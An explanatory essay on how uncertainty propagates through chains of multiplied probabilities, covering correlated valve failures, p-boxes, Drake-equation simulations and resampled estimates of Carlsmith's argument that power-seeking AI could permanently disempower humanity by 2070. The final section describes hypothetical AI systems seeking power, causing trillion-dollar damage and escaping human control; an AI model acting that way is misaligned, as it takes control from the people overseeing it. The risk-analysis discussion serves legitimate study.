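Engineers estimate the failure probability X from one pool of data on similar valves. They don't know X exactly, but they assume it is the same for both valves. If the valves fail independently once X is given, the probability that both fail is X², and its mean is

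E[X²] = E[X]² + Var(X)

An analyst who treats the two estimates as independent leaves the variance of X out of the mean of their product. In the example, E[X] is 0.0015 and E[X²] is 0.000006. The correct mean is therefore 6 failures per million demands, but multiplying the means gives 2.25, which is too low by a factor of 2.7. The variance of the result is also too low, by a factor of about 51.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the analyst conditions properly. Once the first valve has failed, the probability that the second also fails is 0.000006/0.0015, or 0.004, because the first failure is evidence that valves of this type are unreliable. Multiplying 0.0015 by 0.004 gives the correct 6 in a million. An analyst who supposes that the earlier steps in a risk chain have happened, and updates her estimate of each step accordingly, has already allowed for the shared unknown. The error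 comes from using the estimate she held before the first step for the later steps as well.

In a simulation, the solution is to draw one value of X in each run and use it for both valves. The NRC warns in its guidance that this does not cover common-cause failures, such as a flood that disables both valves, which the model must include separately.

The effect grows quickly with the number of identical components. *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation* (Song and Kim, 2023) derives formulas for the ratio of the correct mean to the mean calculated by ignoring the correlation. The table applies these formulas to a failure probability with either a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is five times its median or a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance.

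| Components with the same unknown probability | Ratio, lognormal | Ratio, gamma |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 18 | 11 |
| 4 | 312 | 64 |

With four components, the choice between two standard distributions changes the mean by a factor of almost five. The difference comes from the upper tail, and a small number of failures provides very little information about it.

These large factors apply to single combinations of identical parts. In a complete plant model with 24,083 combinations of failures, Choi found that the correlation raised the mean frequency of core damage only from 1.093 to 1.103 per million years. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, explains that the effect on a plant's total is usually small because many different kinds of failure contribute to the total and because data from the plant itself reduce the reliance on shared estimates.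 Neither reason applies to a typical risk chain, which is a single combination without plant data.

Analysts also disagree about whether pooled data justify assuming full correlation. Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue that the standard treatment overestimates failure rates, and that assuming no correlation gives a more realistic estimate that is still cautious. Their argument is strongest if the spread in the pooled data comes mostly from real differences between valves, because finding that one valve is bad is then weaker evidence that another is. It is weaker if the valves are nearly identical and the engineers lack data on them.

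### Does a probability of a probability reduce to its mean?

In the earlier safeguard example, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 units and the safeguard costs 1. Under the uniform distributions, the expected loss without it is 100 × 0.0198, or 1.98 units, so an analyst who minimises expected loss buys the safeguard. She would make the same choice if she were certain that the probability was 0.0198, so the spread around the mean has no effect on this decision.

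Kyburg generalises the point in *Higher Order Probabilities* (1987). Since a person's ordinary probability for an event must equal the mean of her second-order distribution, she can combine the two levels into one joint distribution, and he sees no conceptual advantage in separating them. Judea Pearl goes further in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, arguing that the model that yields a probability already contains the information about how accurate that probability is. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) describes the resulting position as the view that higher-order probabilities exist but derive entirely from the original model.

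The distribution still matters, beyond its mean, whenever the same unknown comes up twice or the analyst can learn something before she decides. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.01 or 0.99, with equal chances. For a bet on one toss, it is equivalent to a fair coin. But the probability of two heads in two tosses is 0.49, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin, and after one head the probability of another is 0.98. Kyburg and Pearl can accept this, because a joint distribution over the coin's bias and the tosses represents these effects.

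### Does the distribution add information?

Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, distinguish variability, such as real differences between people or machines, from partial ignorance about a quantity. They accept that risk analysts should treat the two separately, but say that the usual tool for this, a simulation with distributions at two levels, often needs assumptions that nobody can justify.

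In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) describes asking a mailing list of risk analysts for the product of two quantities. One was between 0.2 and 0.4, the other was between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else was known. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave the interval [0.06, 0.2]. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic answer, and most of them described a simulation with uniform distributions.

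The simulation makes values in the middle of the range more probable than those near the ends. Ferson points out that nothing in the problem supports this. The product could always be 0.06, or always 0.2. If the product is a dose of some pollutant, high doses could be much more frequent than they are in the simulation, and a limit based on the simulation might fail to protect people.

The invented chain shows how much the choice of distribution can matter. Uniform and log-uniform distributions are two common ways to represent knowing only a range, and both stay within the same four intervals. The log-uniform distribution gives equal weight to equal ratios, so for step 4 the range from 0.05 to 0.1 gets as much weight as the range from 0.25 to 0.5.

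| Distribution for every step | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0198 | about 0.015 | about 0.003 to 0.053 |
| Log-uniform | 0.0097 | about 0.006 | about 0.001 to 0.029 |

The analyst buys the safeguard if the mean is above 0.01, so she buys it under the first distribution but not under the second. Reducing each distribution to its mean is valid, but the mean is only as well supported as the distribution, and she has no reason to adopt either one.

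Assuming independence can distort the result in the same way even when the distributions are well known. In another of Ferson's examples, the product of two variables exceeds a threshold 6.5% of the time when a simulation draws them independently. With the same distributions and no assumption about dependence, the probability can be anywhere from 0 to 25%. Using a measured correlation doesn't remove the problem, because many joint distributions have the same correlation.

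Ferson admits that his argument treats probabilities as frequencies, and that most theorists have given up that view. A subjectivist such as Leonard Savage or Bruno de Finetti would answer that a probability always describes someone's uncertainty, so ignorance and variability need no separate treatment. Ferson replies that a public health agency should report what the evidence shows about frequencies, not the analyst's own beliefs. He also concedes that a uniform distribution may be reasonable when the unknown is a single number.

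That concession matters for risk chains because most of their steps describe events that will happen once or not at all, so there is no long-run frequency for the simulation to get wrong. A subjectivist can fairly say that an analyst who has to decide about the safeguard must weigh the possible values somehow, and should use weights she actually believes. This argument justifies a distribution based on considered judgment about each step, but not a uniform distribution that she used because it was the software's default.

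*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* also asks why someone who is uncertain about a probability should be certain about the distribution over it. Adding a distribution over those distributions raises the same question again, and at some level the analyst has to accept either exact weights or a set with no weights. A small error in the higher-level weights can also change a decision, just as a small error in an ordinary probability can. The same objection applies to intervals, because an analyst who writes [0.1, 0.5] is treating the two endpoints as exact.

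### Probability boxes

An analyst who knows more than a range but less than a full distribution can represent that knowledge with a probability box, or p-box, the pair of curves used in probability bounds analysis. At each value x, the curves give the lowest and highest allowed probability that the quantity is at most x. An interval and an exact distribution are both special cases of a p-box. *Constructing probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) collects methods for building p-boxes from data, theory or several conflicting sources.

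Another of Ferson's problems combines an interval with a probability distribution. One quantity is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3, and the other has a known lognormal distribution with a median of 5. The probability that their product is below 1 is 50% if the first quantity is always 0.2, and 2% if it is always 0.3. The p-box gives that whole range, while a simulation that puts a uniform distribution on the first quantity gives 15%.

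Suppose the analyst in the invented chain adds a median to her interval for each step, giving 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.15 for steps 1 to 4. Half of the weight for step 4 is then between 0.05 and 0.15, and the other half is between 0.15 and 0.5. The mean for step 4 is lowest, at 0.10, if each half sits at its lower end, and highest, at 0.325, if each half sits at its upper end. If the estimates are independent, multiplying the lowest means of all four steps, and then the highest, shows that the mean for the whole chain is between 0.002 and 0.043.

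By specifying a median for each of the four steps, she has cut the ratio from 450 to 21 without assuming the shape of any distribution. The range still contains 0.01, so the decision about the safeguard remains open. If she no longer assumes that the steps are independent, the upper bound on the mean rises to 0.071. The mean reaches that bound when all four steps are in their upper halves together.

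P-boxes can become uninformative when nothing is known about dependence. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) returns to the engineers' example of a pressure tank. With an interval for each component, the probability of rupture is 30 to 41 in a million if failures are independent, 29 to 66 under a mix of dependence assumptions, and 25 to 191 with no assumptions. With p-boxes instead of intervals, the result is a probability about the rupture probability. Its bounds are [0.88, 1] under the mixed assumptions and [0, 1] with none. According to the paper, the [0, 1] result gives no guarantee about the tank's reliability.

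An analyst can avoid this if she knows something about the dependence. If she can specify or estimate a plausible form of dependence, *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) recommends using a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. If she can't justify any form, the paper recommends using the Boole–Fréchet bounds instead.

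### Sets of second-order distributions

The analyst can also list the second-order distributions she is unwilling to rule out, instead of bounding a curve. If she allows each step of the invented chain to be uniform or log-uniform, with independent estimates, the probability of catastrophe is between 0.0097 and 0.0198. The upper bound is only about twice the lower, but the range depends entirely on which distributions she listed. If she adds the case in which all four uniform estimates rise and fall together, the upper bound increases to 0.035.

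With such a set, she can use the decision rules for credal sets. Under the maxmin rule she buys the safeguard, because under the worst distribution in the set her expected loss without it is more than 1 unit. A stricter standard requires the safeguard to do at least as well under every distribution. This standard narrowly fails to settle the choice, because at the lower bound the expected loss without the safeguard is 0.97 units, so buying it would cost her 0.03 units more than it saves.

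Sets of this kind can also dilate. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives an example with two coin tosses in which the second-order range widens whatever the first toss shows. It widens less than the ordinary range because each member of the higher-level set is an average of ordinary distributions, so the extreme cases partly cancel. Going further requires a uniform weighting over the whole set, which the paper only conjectures to exist when the set is infinite. Such a weighting would again treat all possibilities as equally plausible without evidence, but one level higher.

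## Simulations of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox

The best-known case of replacing single numbers with distributions in a long product concerns alien life rather than catastrophes. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos where everybody was, meaning aliens. The Fermi paradox is that astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations, even though the galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life at each one should have produced plenty of them.

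The expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which the radio astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961. It gives N, the average number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way at any one time, as a product of seven factors:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The table explains the factors and gives the ranges that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, chose for them.

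| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R | New stars per year | 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Share of those planets on which life arises | (explained below) |
| f_i | Share of those on which intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Share of intelligent civilisations that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
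| L | Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Most people who use the equation put in one number per factor. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this habit creates the paradox.

### Nine factors and 100 billion stars

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with an invented example in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises at a star. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. An analyst who uses the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gets 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, she would expect 100 civilisations and put the probability of there being none at 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

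If she instead draws each factor independently from a uniform distribution over its range, and repeats this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21% of the draws. The expected number of civilisations is still 100, because the factors are independent. But about 82% of the draws give an N below 100, and the median is about 9. A few draws with an N in the thousands keep the mean up.

With intervals alone, N would lie between 0 and 51,200, so the probability of an empty galaxy could be anything from practically 0 to 1. That would also remove the paradox, but it wouldn't show whether an empty galaxy is likely.

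The 21% figure depends on ranges that extend down to zero. If each factor were uniform between 0.05 and 0.15, the expected number would still be 100, but the probability of an empty galaxy would be well under 1 in 1,000.

It also relies on nine separate unknowns. If one unknown sets all nine factors to the same value, they are either all low or all high.

| | Midpoints only | Nine separate unknowns | One shared unknown |
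|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of N | 100 | 100 | 5,120 |
| Median of N | 100 | about 9 | 100 |
| Probability of an empty galaxy | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 21% | 28% |

The shared unknown raises the expected number of civilisations about 51-fold but also makes an empty galaxy more likely. So an analyst can't tell from the expected number how surprising it would be to find none.

For a single star, spread makes no difference when the factors are independent. The probability of a civilisation is one in a billion whether it is calculated from midpoints or distributions. Spread matters for the galaxy because 100 billion stars share the same unknown probability, p. The chance that none of them has a civilisation is the average of (1 − p) raised to the power of 100 billion, which depends heavily on how much of the distribution of p is close to zero. Sandberg and colleagues estimate the probability of a low outcome,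 which spread can change even when the mean stays the same. Estimating the probability of one particular catastrophe is like estimating the probability for one star, so the mean is the answer. This difference matters when people apply the method to AI risk.

### Recombining published estimates

For their first realistic model, Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of published estimates of N, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million. Of these, 64% are above 100, and anyone who accepted one of those higher estimates would face a paradox. Sandberg and colleagues then built new estimates by picking a published value for each factor at random and multiplying the values together.

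The recombined estimates have a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, yet 30% of them are below 1, with a confidence interval of 27% to 52%. About 10%, with an interval of 0.2% to 20%, are below 10⁻¹⁰, the level at which the authors consider humanity alone in the observable universe.

N is an average, so an N below 1 doesn't guarantee an empty galaxy. If N is 1, the probability that the galaxy is empty is e⁻¹, or 37%. Sandberg and colleagues use the probability that N is below 1 because it is simpler and, by their calculation, differs from the probability of an empty galaxy by only about 1% here.

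Recombining has the same weakness as multiplying the two forecasters' ranges, which included results that neither believed. No published estimate of N is below 0.0003, but the recombined estimates have a low tail that spans more than 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They reflect the values researchers have proposed for each factor, not what any of them believes about the product.

The lowest published values are also somewhat suspect. A critic traced six of them to their sources and found that four were wrong, because the number was either missing from the source or referred to something else. This weakens the 10% figure most, because it depends on the extreme low tail.

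### The origin of life

The second model uses the authors' own judgment of what science can rule out. Six factors get log-uniform distributions over the ranges in the table. For the seventh, the share of habitable planets on which life arises, they start with the chemistry. Suppose life starts at a rate of λ events per unit of volume and time in a suitable mixture. A planet with a volume V of the mixture and a period t in which life can start then has an expected λVt events, and the probability of at least one is

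f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt)

Sandberg and colleagues consider t, the time available for life to start, uncertain by about 3 orders of magnitude, because life might be able to start at any time or only during a rare geological episode. They consider V, the volume in which it could start, uncertain by 20 orders of magnitude or more, because the chemistry may require a thin film of warm material rather than a whole ocean.

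The rate λ is much harder to estimate. A moderately large protein would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to find its folded shape by random search. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected them for it, but there was no such selection before life began, and nobody knows what chemical shortcut took its place. Sandberg and colleagues conservatively put the uncertainty about λVt as a whole at 200 orders of magnitude. They model it as a lognormal distribution with a median of one event per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

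With a spread this wide, f_l falls between 1% and 99% in only about 2% of draws. In almost all the rest, life arises nearly everywhere or nearly nowhere.

The resulting N has a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32, with a 52% probability of being below 1 and a 38% probability of being below 10⁻¹⁰. If every other factor is fixed at the most optimistic value in the literature, these probabilities are still 41% and 32%.

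The 52% is close to one half because half of the draws put the expected number of life-creating events below one per planet, and most of those are so far below it that the other factors can't compensate. The result depends heavily on where the distribution is centred. Moving the median up by ten orders of magnitude lowers the 52% only to about 45%, an effect that Sandberg and colleagues rightly call minor. But moving it by one standard deviation, or 50 orders of magnitude, gives about 22% if the move is up and 84% if it is down. They chose a median of one event per planet because it is high and so works against their conclusion, but they admit that it is highly unclear where the centre should be.

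### Two rebuilds and a difference in units

Lumina, which makes the modelling software Analytica, rebuilt the model and got a 48% probability that N is below 1, instead of 52%. It examined the original code but couldn't explain the difference. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, also got 48%, and got 26% instead of 38% for the observable universe.

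The likely explanation is the unit of the standard deviation. If the 50 means powers of ten, as the original text says, the model gives 52% for the galaxy with a median N of 0.32, exactly as published, and it gives 39% for the observable universe. Lumina applied the 50 to natural logarithms, which makes the standard deviation only about 22 powers of ten. The model then gives 48% for the galaxy, with a median N of about 1.9, and 27% for the observable universe, very close to both rebuilds. Cutting the spread by more than half barely changes the galaxy result but lowers the result for the observable universe by about a third.

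Lumina also tried a second version of the life factor, in which λ, V and t each have a log-uniform distribution. The probability that N is below 1 then rises to 84%, because the range for λ extends much further down than up.

### Objections to the model

Critics say that the conclusion follows from the unusual treatment of one factor, the origin of life (f_l). Its distribution spans 200 orders of magnitude, while all the other factors have log-uniform distributions over only a few. Lumina considers this range too extreme. With f_l fixed at 16%, Lumina found a 17% probability that N is below 1, and with a milder distribution averaging about 9%, the probability was 23%. Both results are lower than 52%, but still high enough that an empty galaxy would not be very surprising.

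The claim about the observable universe is less robust. When the other six factors are at their lower ends, N is 0.00001 × f_l, so N can be below 10⁻¹⁰ only if f_l is below 1 in 100,000. If f_l were log-uniform like the other factors, with a range of 0.01 to 1, the probability of an N below 1 would be about 20%. But N couldn't be less than 10⁻⁷, so the chosen ranges would make the probability of being alone in the observable universe zero.

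The dispute is therefore about whether to take extremely small values of f_l seriously. A critic can argue that life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet's formation, which suggests that it starts easily. Sandberg and colleagues reply that observers can only exist on planets where life started. If intelligence also takes billions of years to evolve, most observers will live on planets where life started early, even if an early start is rare.

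Estimates based on life's early start on Earth can also assume their answer from the outset. Some begin with a uniform distribution for the probability of life. Verendel and Häggström (2015) point out in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* that life might require the chance assembly of one long molecule, which could make its probability less than 10⁻⁵⁰. A uniform distribution gives that possibility a weight of only 10⁻⁵⁰, which practically rules it out before anyone looks at the evidence.

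Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, also give an independent argument for the all-or-nothing shape. They borrow an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone tries to dissolve an unknown compound in many beakers of water. It will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none, because an even split would require conditions in the room to be right at the threshold for dissolving. The same could be true of life on similar planets.

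They also get this shape from a population model. If x is the rate at which civilisations arise on empty sites divided by the rate at which they die out, the occupied share of sites settles at x/(1 + x). If x could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, the share is almost always near 0 or near 1. This supports the two peaks in the distribution of f_l but doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

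Another objection is that four of the seven factors are fractions that can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so added uncertainty mostly pushes N down. The factors should be multiplied because every step has to happen, but alternative routes to life should be added together first, so that a newly discovered route could only raise f_l. A model that treats such a discovery only as a reason to widen the range can lower the estimated chance of life. Sandberg and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that some alternative genetic systems may never lead to complex life.

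The last objection is that the factors may not be independent. In a blog post, *The Drake equation and correlations*, Sandberg examines physical causes of correlation, such as life spreading between planets, gamma-ray bursts that sterilise whole regions, and civilisations that colonise their surroundings. He concludes that none of them is likely to cause massive correlations. These causes make the factors vary together from place to place, but the estimates could also be linked, as in the last column of the nine-factor table. The link there made an empty galaxy more likely, so assuming independence doesn't necessarily favour the authors' conclusion.

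### Updating on an empty sky

The figures so far do not account for the fact that nobody has detected another civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues use Bayes' rule to include this, and the effect depends on what they assume the lack of a detection rules out.

| Evidence used | N below 1 | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
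| No civilisation within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using the energy of a whole galaxy | 66% | 54% |
| No civilisation has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio searches have covered so little of the galaxy that finding no signal hardly changes the probabilities. The observation in the last row is much stronger evidence, but only if civilisations can and do spread between stars. If they can but never choose to, or if they are here and we fail to recognise them, the probabilities move back towards those in the first row.

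The update also bears on humanity's own prospects. Robin Hanson called whatever prevents dead matter from becoming a visible interstellar civilisation the "Great Filter". The hard step may be behind us, for instance the origin of life, or ahead of us, in which case civilisations like ours usually fail. Hanson and Nick Bostrom concluded that finding life elsewhere would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

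Sandberg and colleagues find that an empty sky is only weak evidence about our future. Depending on the evidence used, the median for f_l, the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises, falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median for L, how long civilisations last, falls by a factor of about two at most. Bayes' rule lowers the most uncertain factors most, and in their model the origin of life is far more uncertain than the survival of civilisations. They say that the conclusion can change if the past steps are uncertain by less than about 7 orders of magnitude. A critic who gives f_l a range of two orders of magnitude and keeps the range of three for intelligence is below that limit, and so can't rely on their conclusion.

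Verendel and Häggström show that dependence between the estimates can reverse Hanson and Bostrom's argument. They use three probabilities: that a planet develops primitive life, that such life reaches our level, and that a civilisation at our level becomes visible across the universe. If the distributions are independent, finding primitive life elsewhere lowers the expected value of the third probability. They then make all three probabilities equal, because a universe may be generally friendly or hostile to complexity. In that case, finding life is evidence of a friendly universe and raises the expected value of the third probability. They think perfect correlation is too extreme to be a good assumption, but the example shows that the direction of the update depends on how the estimates are linked.

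### Whether humanity counts as evidence

Baak and Snoek also use the evidence that at least one civilisation exists. If the expected number in the observable universe is n, the probability of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. This is below 5% when n is below 0.051, so they exclude values of n below that threshold. In their rebuild, this lowers the probability that N is below 1 from 48% to 32%, and the probability that n is below 1 from 26% to 2.4%. A hard cut-off is a rough way to update, and weighting each value of n by 1 − e⁻ⁿ instead would reduce the 2.4% to under 1%.

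Even so, an expected number of civilisations above 1 doesn't guarantee that more than one exists. If the expected number, n, is exactly 1 and at least one civilisation exists, the probability of another is 42%.

The result depends on counting our own existence as evidence about how easily civilisations arise. Baak and Snoek follow the astronomer Daniel Whitmire, who compares our existence to a coin landing heads many times in a row. A test of whether the coin is fair should use the probability of that run before the tosses, because afterwards the run is certain. He argues that we should likewise use the probability of life on Earth before it began.

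Kipping and Lewis take the opposite view and call our existence useless as data, because we could only have observed a success. The coin comparison doesn't account for this, since a person watching a coin can also see it land tails. Verendel and Häggström also leave our existence out, but they regard the question of whether to count it as unsettled, and Baak and Snoek accept that their result depends on the answer. The choice changes the probability of being alone in the observable universe by a factor of ten or more, a larger effect than any of the radio searches had.

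### The probability of contact

Silence could have causes other than a low N. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) estimate the probability that Earth would have received a signal in the roughly 65 years it has been able to. In their model, each habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which it sends detectable signals. Planets can also fall back to an earlier stage. A signal counts only if it comes from within 500 light-years and reaches Earth during those 65 years.

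They drew 100,000 random sets of values for the durations of the stages, the extinction rates and the extra danger to life near red dwarf stars. If 10% of stars have a habitable planet, the median probability of contact is below 7%, and if 60% do, it is below 42%. They also looked at sets in which a planet takes about as long as Earth did to reach the Space Age and stays there for 100 to 10,000 years on average. The median is then below 5.4%, even if 60% of stars have a habitable planet. They conclude that we should expect silence if Earth is typical.

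The medians don't fully support this conclusion, because the distribution again has two peaks. With 10% of stars habitable, 45% of the sets give a contact probability of 5% or less, but many others give one close to 1. Someone who considers all the sets equally plausible should use the mean as her probability of contact, and the mean could be far above 7%. Silence would still not be very surprising, since its probability is at least 95% in nearly half of the sets.

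## Simulations of an argument for AI catastrophe

In 2022 a health economist applied Sandberg and colleagues' resampling method to AI and concluded that most experts had overestimated the risk of catastrophe by almost a factor of ten. The method needs a chain of steps with a published probability for each. The economist found only one such chain, along with ten reviews containing different probabilities for the same steps.

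### Six steps to 2070

The chain came from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI systems were to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 65% |
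| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
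| 6. This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential (an existential catastrophe) | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps. Using low and high values for every step, he got results from about 1% to 40%. The low end was 0.1% in an earlier draft, so the revision cut the ratio of the high end to the low end from 400 to 40. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

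In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the steps. Small increases in the steps would have been enough. For example, raising the first five by at most 12 percentage points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, gives 10.4%.

Open Philanthropy asked about a dozen people to review the argument, and their overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 77%. The highest came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk. Soares gave a premise like step 3 a probability of 95%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. He also put the probability of catastrophe following from there at 95%, whereas Carlsmith's estimates for the last three steps multiply to 25%. Soares expected governments and companies to respond incompetently, and doubted that a failure large enough to alarm them would also be small enough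 to correct. Estimates for step 1 were spread almost evenly from low to high, while nearly all reviewers put step 6 close to 100%.

The company Good Judgment later asked its superforecasters to assess the same premises, as Carlsmith describes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Their overall estimate was about 1%.

### What has changed since

These numbers are now out of date, especially for step 1. Half of the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 expected the chance of human-level AI to reach 50% between 2031 and 2036, more than thirty years before Carlsmith's deadline. Setting step 1 to 100% and keeping the other steps unchanged raises his estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. Setting step 2 to 100% as well raises it to 9.9%. But it would be odd to keep the other steps unchanged, because if AI arrives early, there is less time to solve the problem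 in step 3.

Evidence about the later steps is harder to turn into numbers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points to new research on AI systems that undermine human control, but still describes assessing such risks as more prediction than empirical science. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a literature review, still treats Carlsmith's argument as one of the main accounts of how humans could lose control. Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's original reviewers, still rejects the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that it needs a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals will all find power useful, and that none of the leading defences establishes that version.

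Most newer figures are direct estimates of the whole risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 1,321 AI researchers with those of language models. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. The language models' mean was 10.2%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The language models agreed more closely with one another, but this is weak evidence that their answers are accurate, since models trained on similar text may share the same errors.

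### Five thousand resampled chains

The 2022 essay changed Carlsmith's question by assuming that advanced AI would be invented, dropping the 2070 deadline and separating AI that is out of control from AI that people deliberately misuse. Forty-two readers of AI-risk forums and blogs answered a survey about each step, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. The economist then built 5,000 chains by picking one answer at random for each step, as Sandberg and colleagues had done with published values for the Drake equation.

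| Summary of the survey | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Without uncertainty about the steps | 18.7% |
| Ordinary mean of the resampled chains | roughly 15% |
| Geometric mean of their odds | 1.6% |

About half of the chains gave a probability below 3%, and about 5% gave 50% or more. The essay's main conclusion was that we probably live in a "low-risk world".

The headline figure of 1.6% comes from the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. This method gives very small values a lot of influence. If two chains give 0.1% and 50%, their ordinary mean is 25%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 3.1%.

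Forecasters sometimes combine different people's estimates this way, but it doesn't give the right probability for someone who considers each of the 5,000 chains equally plausible. If she sold tickets for 0.016 each that paid 1 unit if catastrophe occurred, she would expect to pay out about 0.15 per ticket. The economist acknowledged that the fair betting odds were open to argument and asked readers to look at the whole distribution instead. But most of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% came from the choice of average, since the ordinary mean of the same chains was about 15%.

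### The essay's own checks

The economist repeated the calculation with only the self-described experts, and then with the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, adjusted to fit the new question. The share of chains below 3% fell from about half to between 35% and 40%.

The economist also checked that the method doesn't produce low numbers by itself. This test changed each of Carlsmith's original estimates by no more than 1%, resampled the results, and gave almost exactly Carlsmith's original answer. Low-risk chains appear only when the answers for a step differ widely.

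Merging steps that arguably belong together shortened the chain from six steps to four. This produced fewer very low results but hardly changed the geometric mean, which partly answers the complaint that anyone can lower a risk estimate by adding steps. It doesn't help if the chain's structure is wrong, and the essay concedes that it may be wrong to follow a single AI system, because containing one system doesn't guarantee that people will contain the next.

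The essay describes the method as "incredibly brittle" when the answers to different steps are correlated, and they probably are. A person who thinks alignment is hard may well also think that a misaligned system would be hard to stop, as Soares does. Suppose an optimist gives two steps 10% each and a pessimist gives them 90% each. Multiplying each person's answers gives 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Resampling adds two chains that combine one person's answer with the other's, a view that neither person holds. Each of these chains gives 9%, so the average drops to 25%.

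The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers may show the same effect. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* puts the reviewers' median at 9.15%. But when it fits a distribution to their answers for each of the six steps and draws from those distributions independently, half of the resulting probabilities are below 1%.

### When survival is the chain

Members of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project wrote partly in reply to the 2022 essay. They started from Carlsmith's 5% estimate and gradually widened the distribution around each of his six probabilities. The median for the whole chain fell to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. They concluded that the fall in risk was an illusion.

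Their best argument is that the effect reverses in a model where survival, rather than catastrophe, requires every step to happen. The earlier example of two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, can illustrate this.

| Model | Catastrophe if each step is exactly 50% | Median with the spread | Mean with the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs both steps | 25% | 9% | 25% |
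| Survival needs both steps | 75% | 91% | 75% |

The same uncertainty lowers the median probability of catastrophe in the first model and raises it in the second, but it doesn't change the mean in either.

Rewording the steps doesn't reverse the effect. Carlsmith's appendix restates his six premises as reasons for hope, such as "there won't be strong incentives", and reaches the same 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Survival still requires only one of the hopeful statements to be true, so the formula is the same and more spread would still lower the median risk. The effect reverses only if the analyst believes that survival has several separate requirements.

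Soares expects many groups to work on advanced AI, any one of which could cause a catastrophe, so he thinks someone has to build a safe system and use it to stop the others. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith asks whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, and Lifland would rather ask whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. He thinks Carlsmith's framing may push estimates down. The foundation executive Holden Karnofsky, however, has argued that humanity could muddle through without meeting any fixed list of conditions, as it has with earlier threats. The project suggests being uncertain about the framing too, and comparing full models of both kinds.

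### Is the effect ever real?

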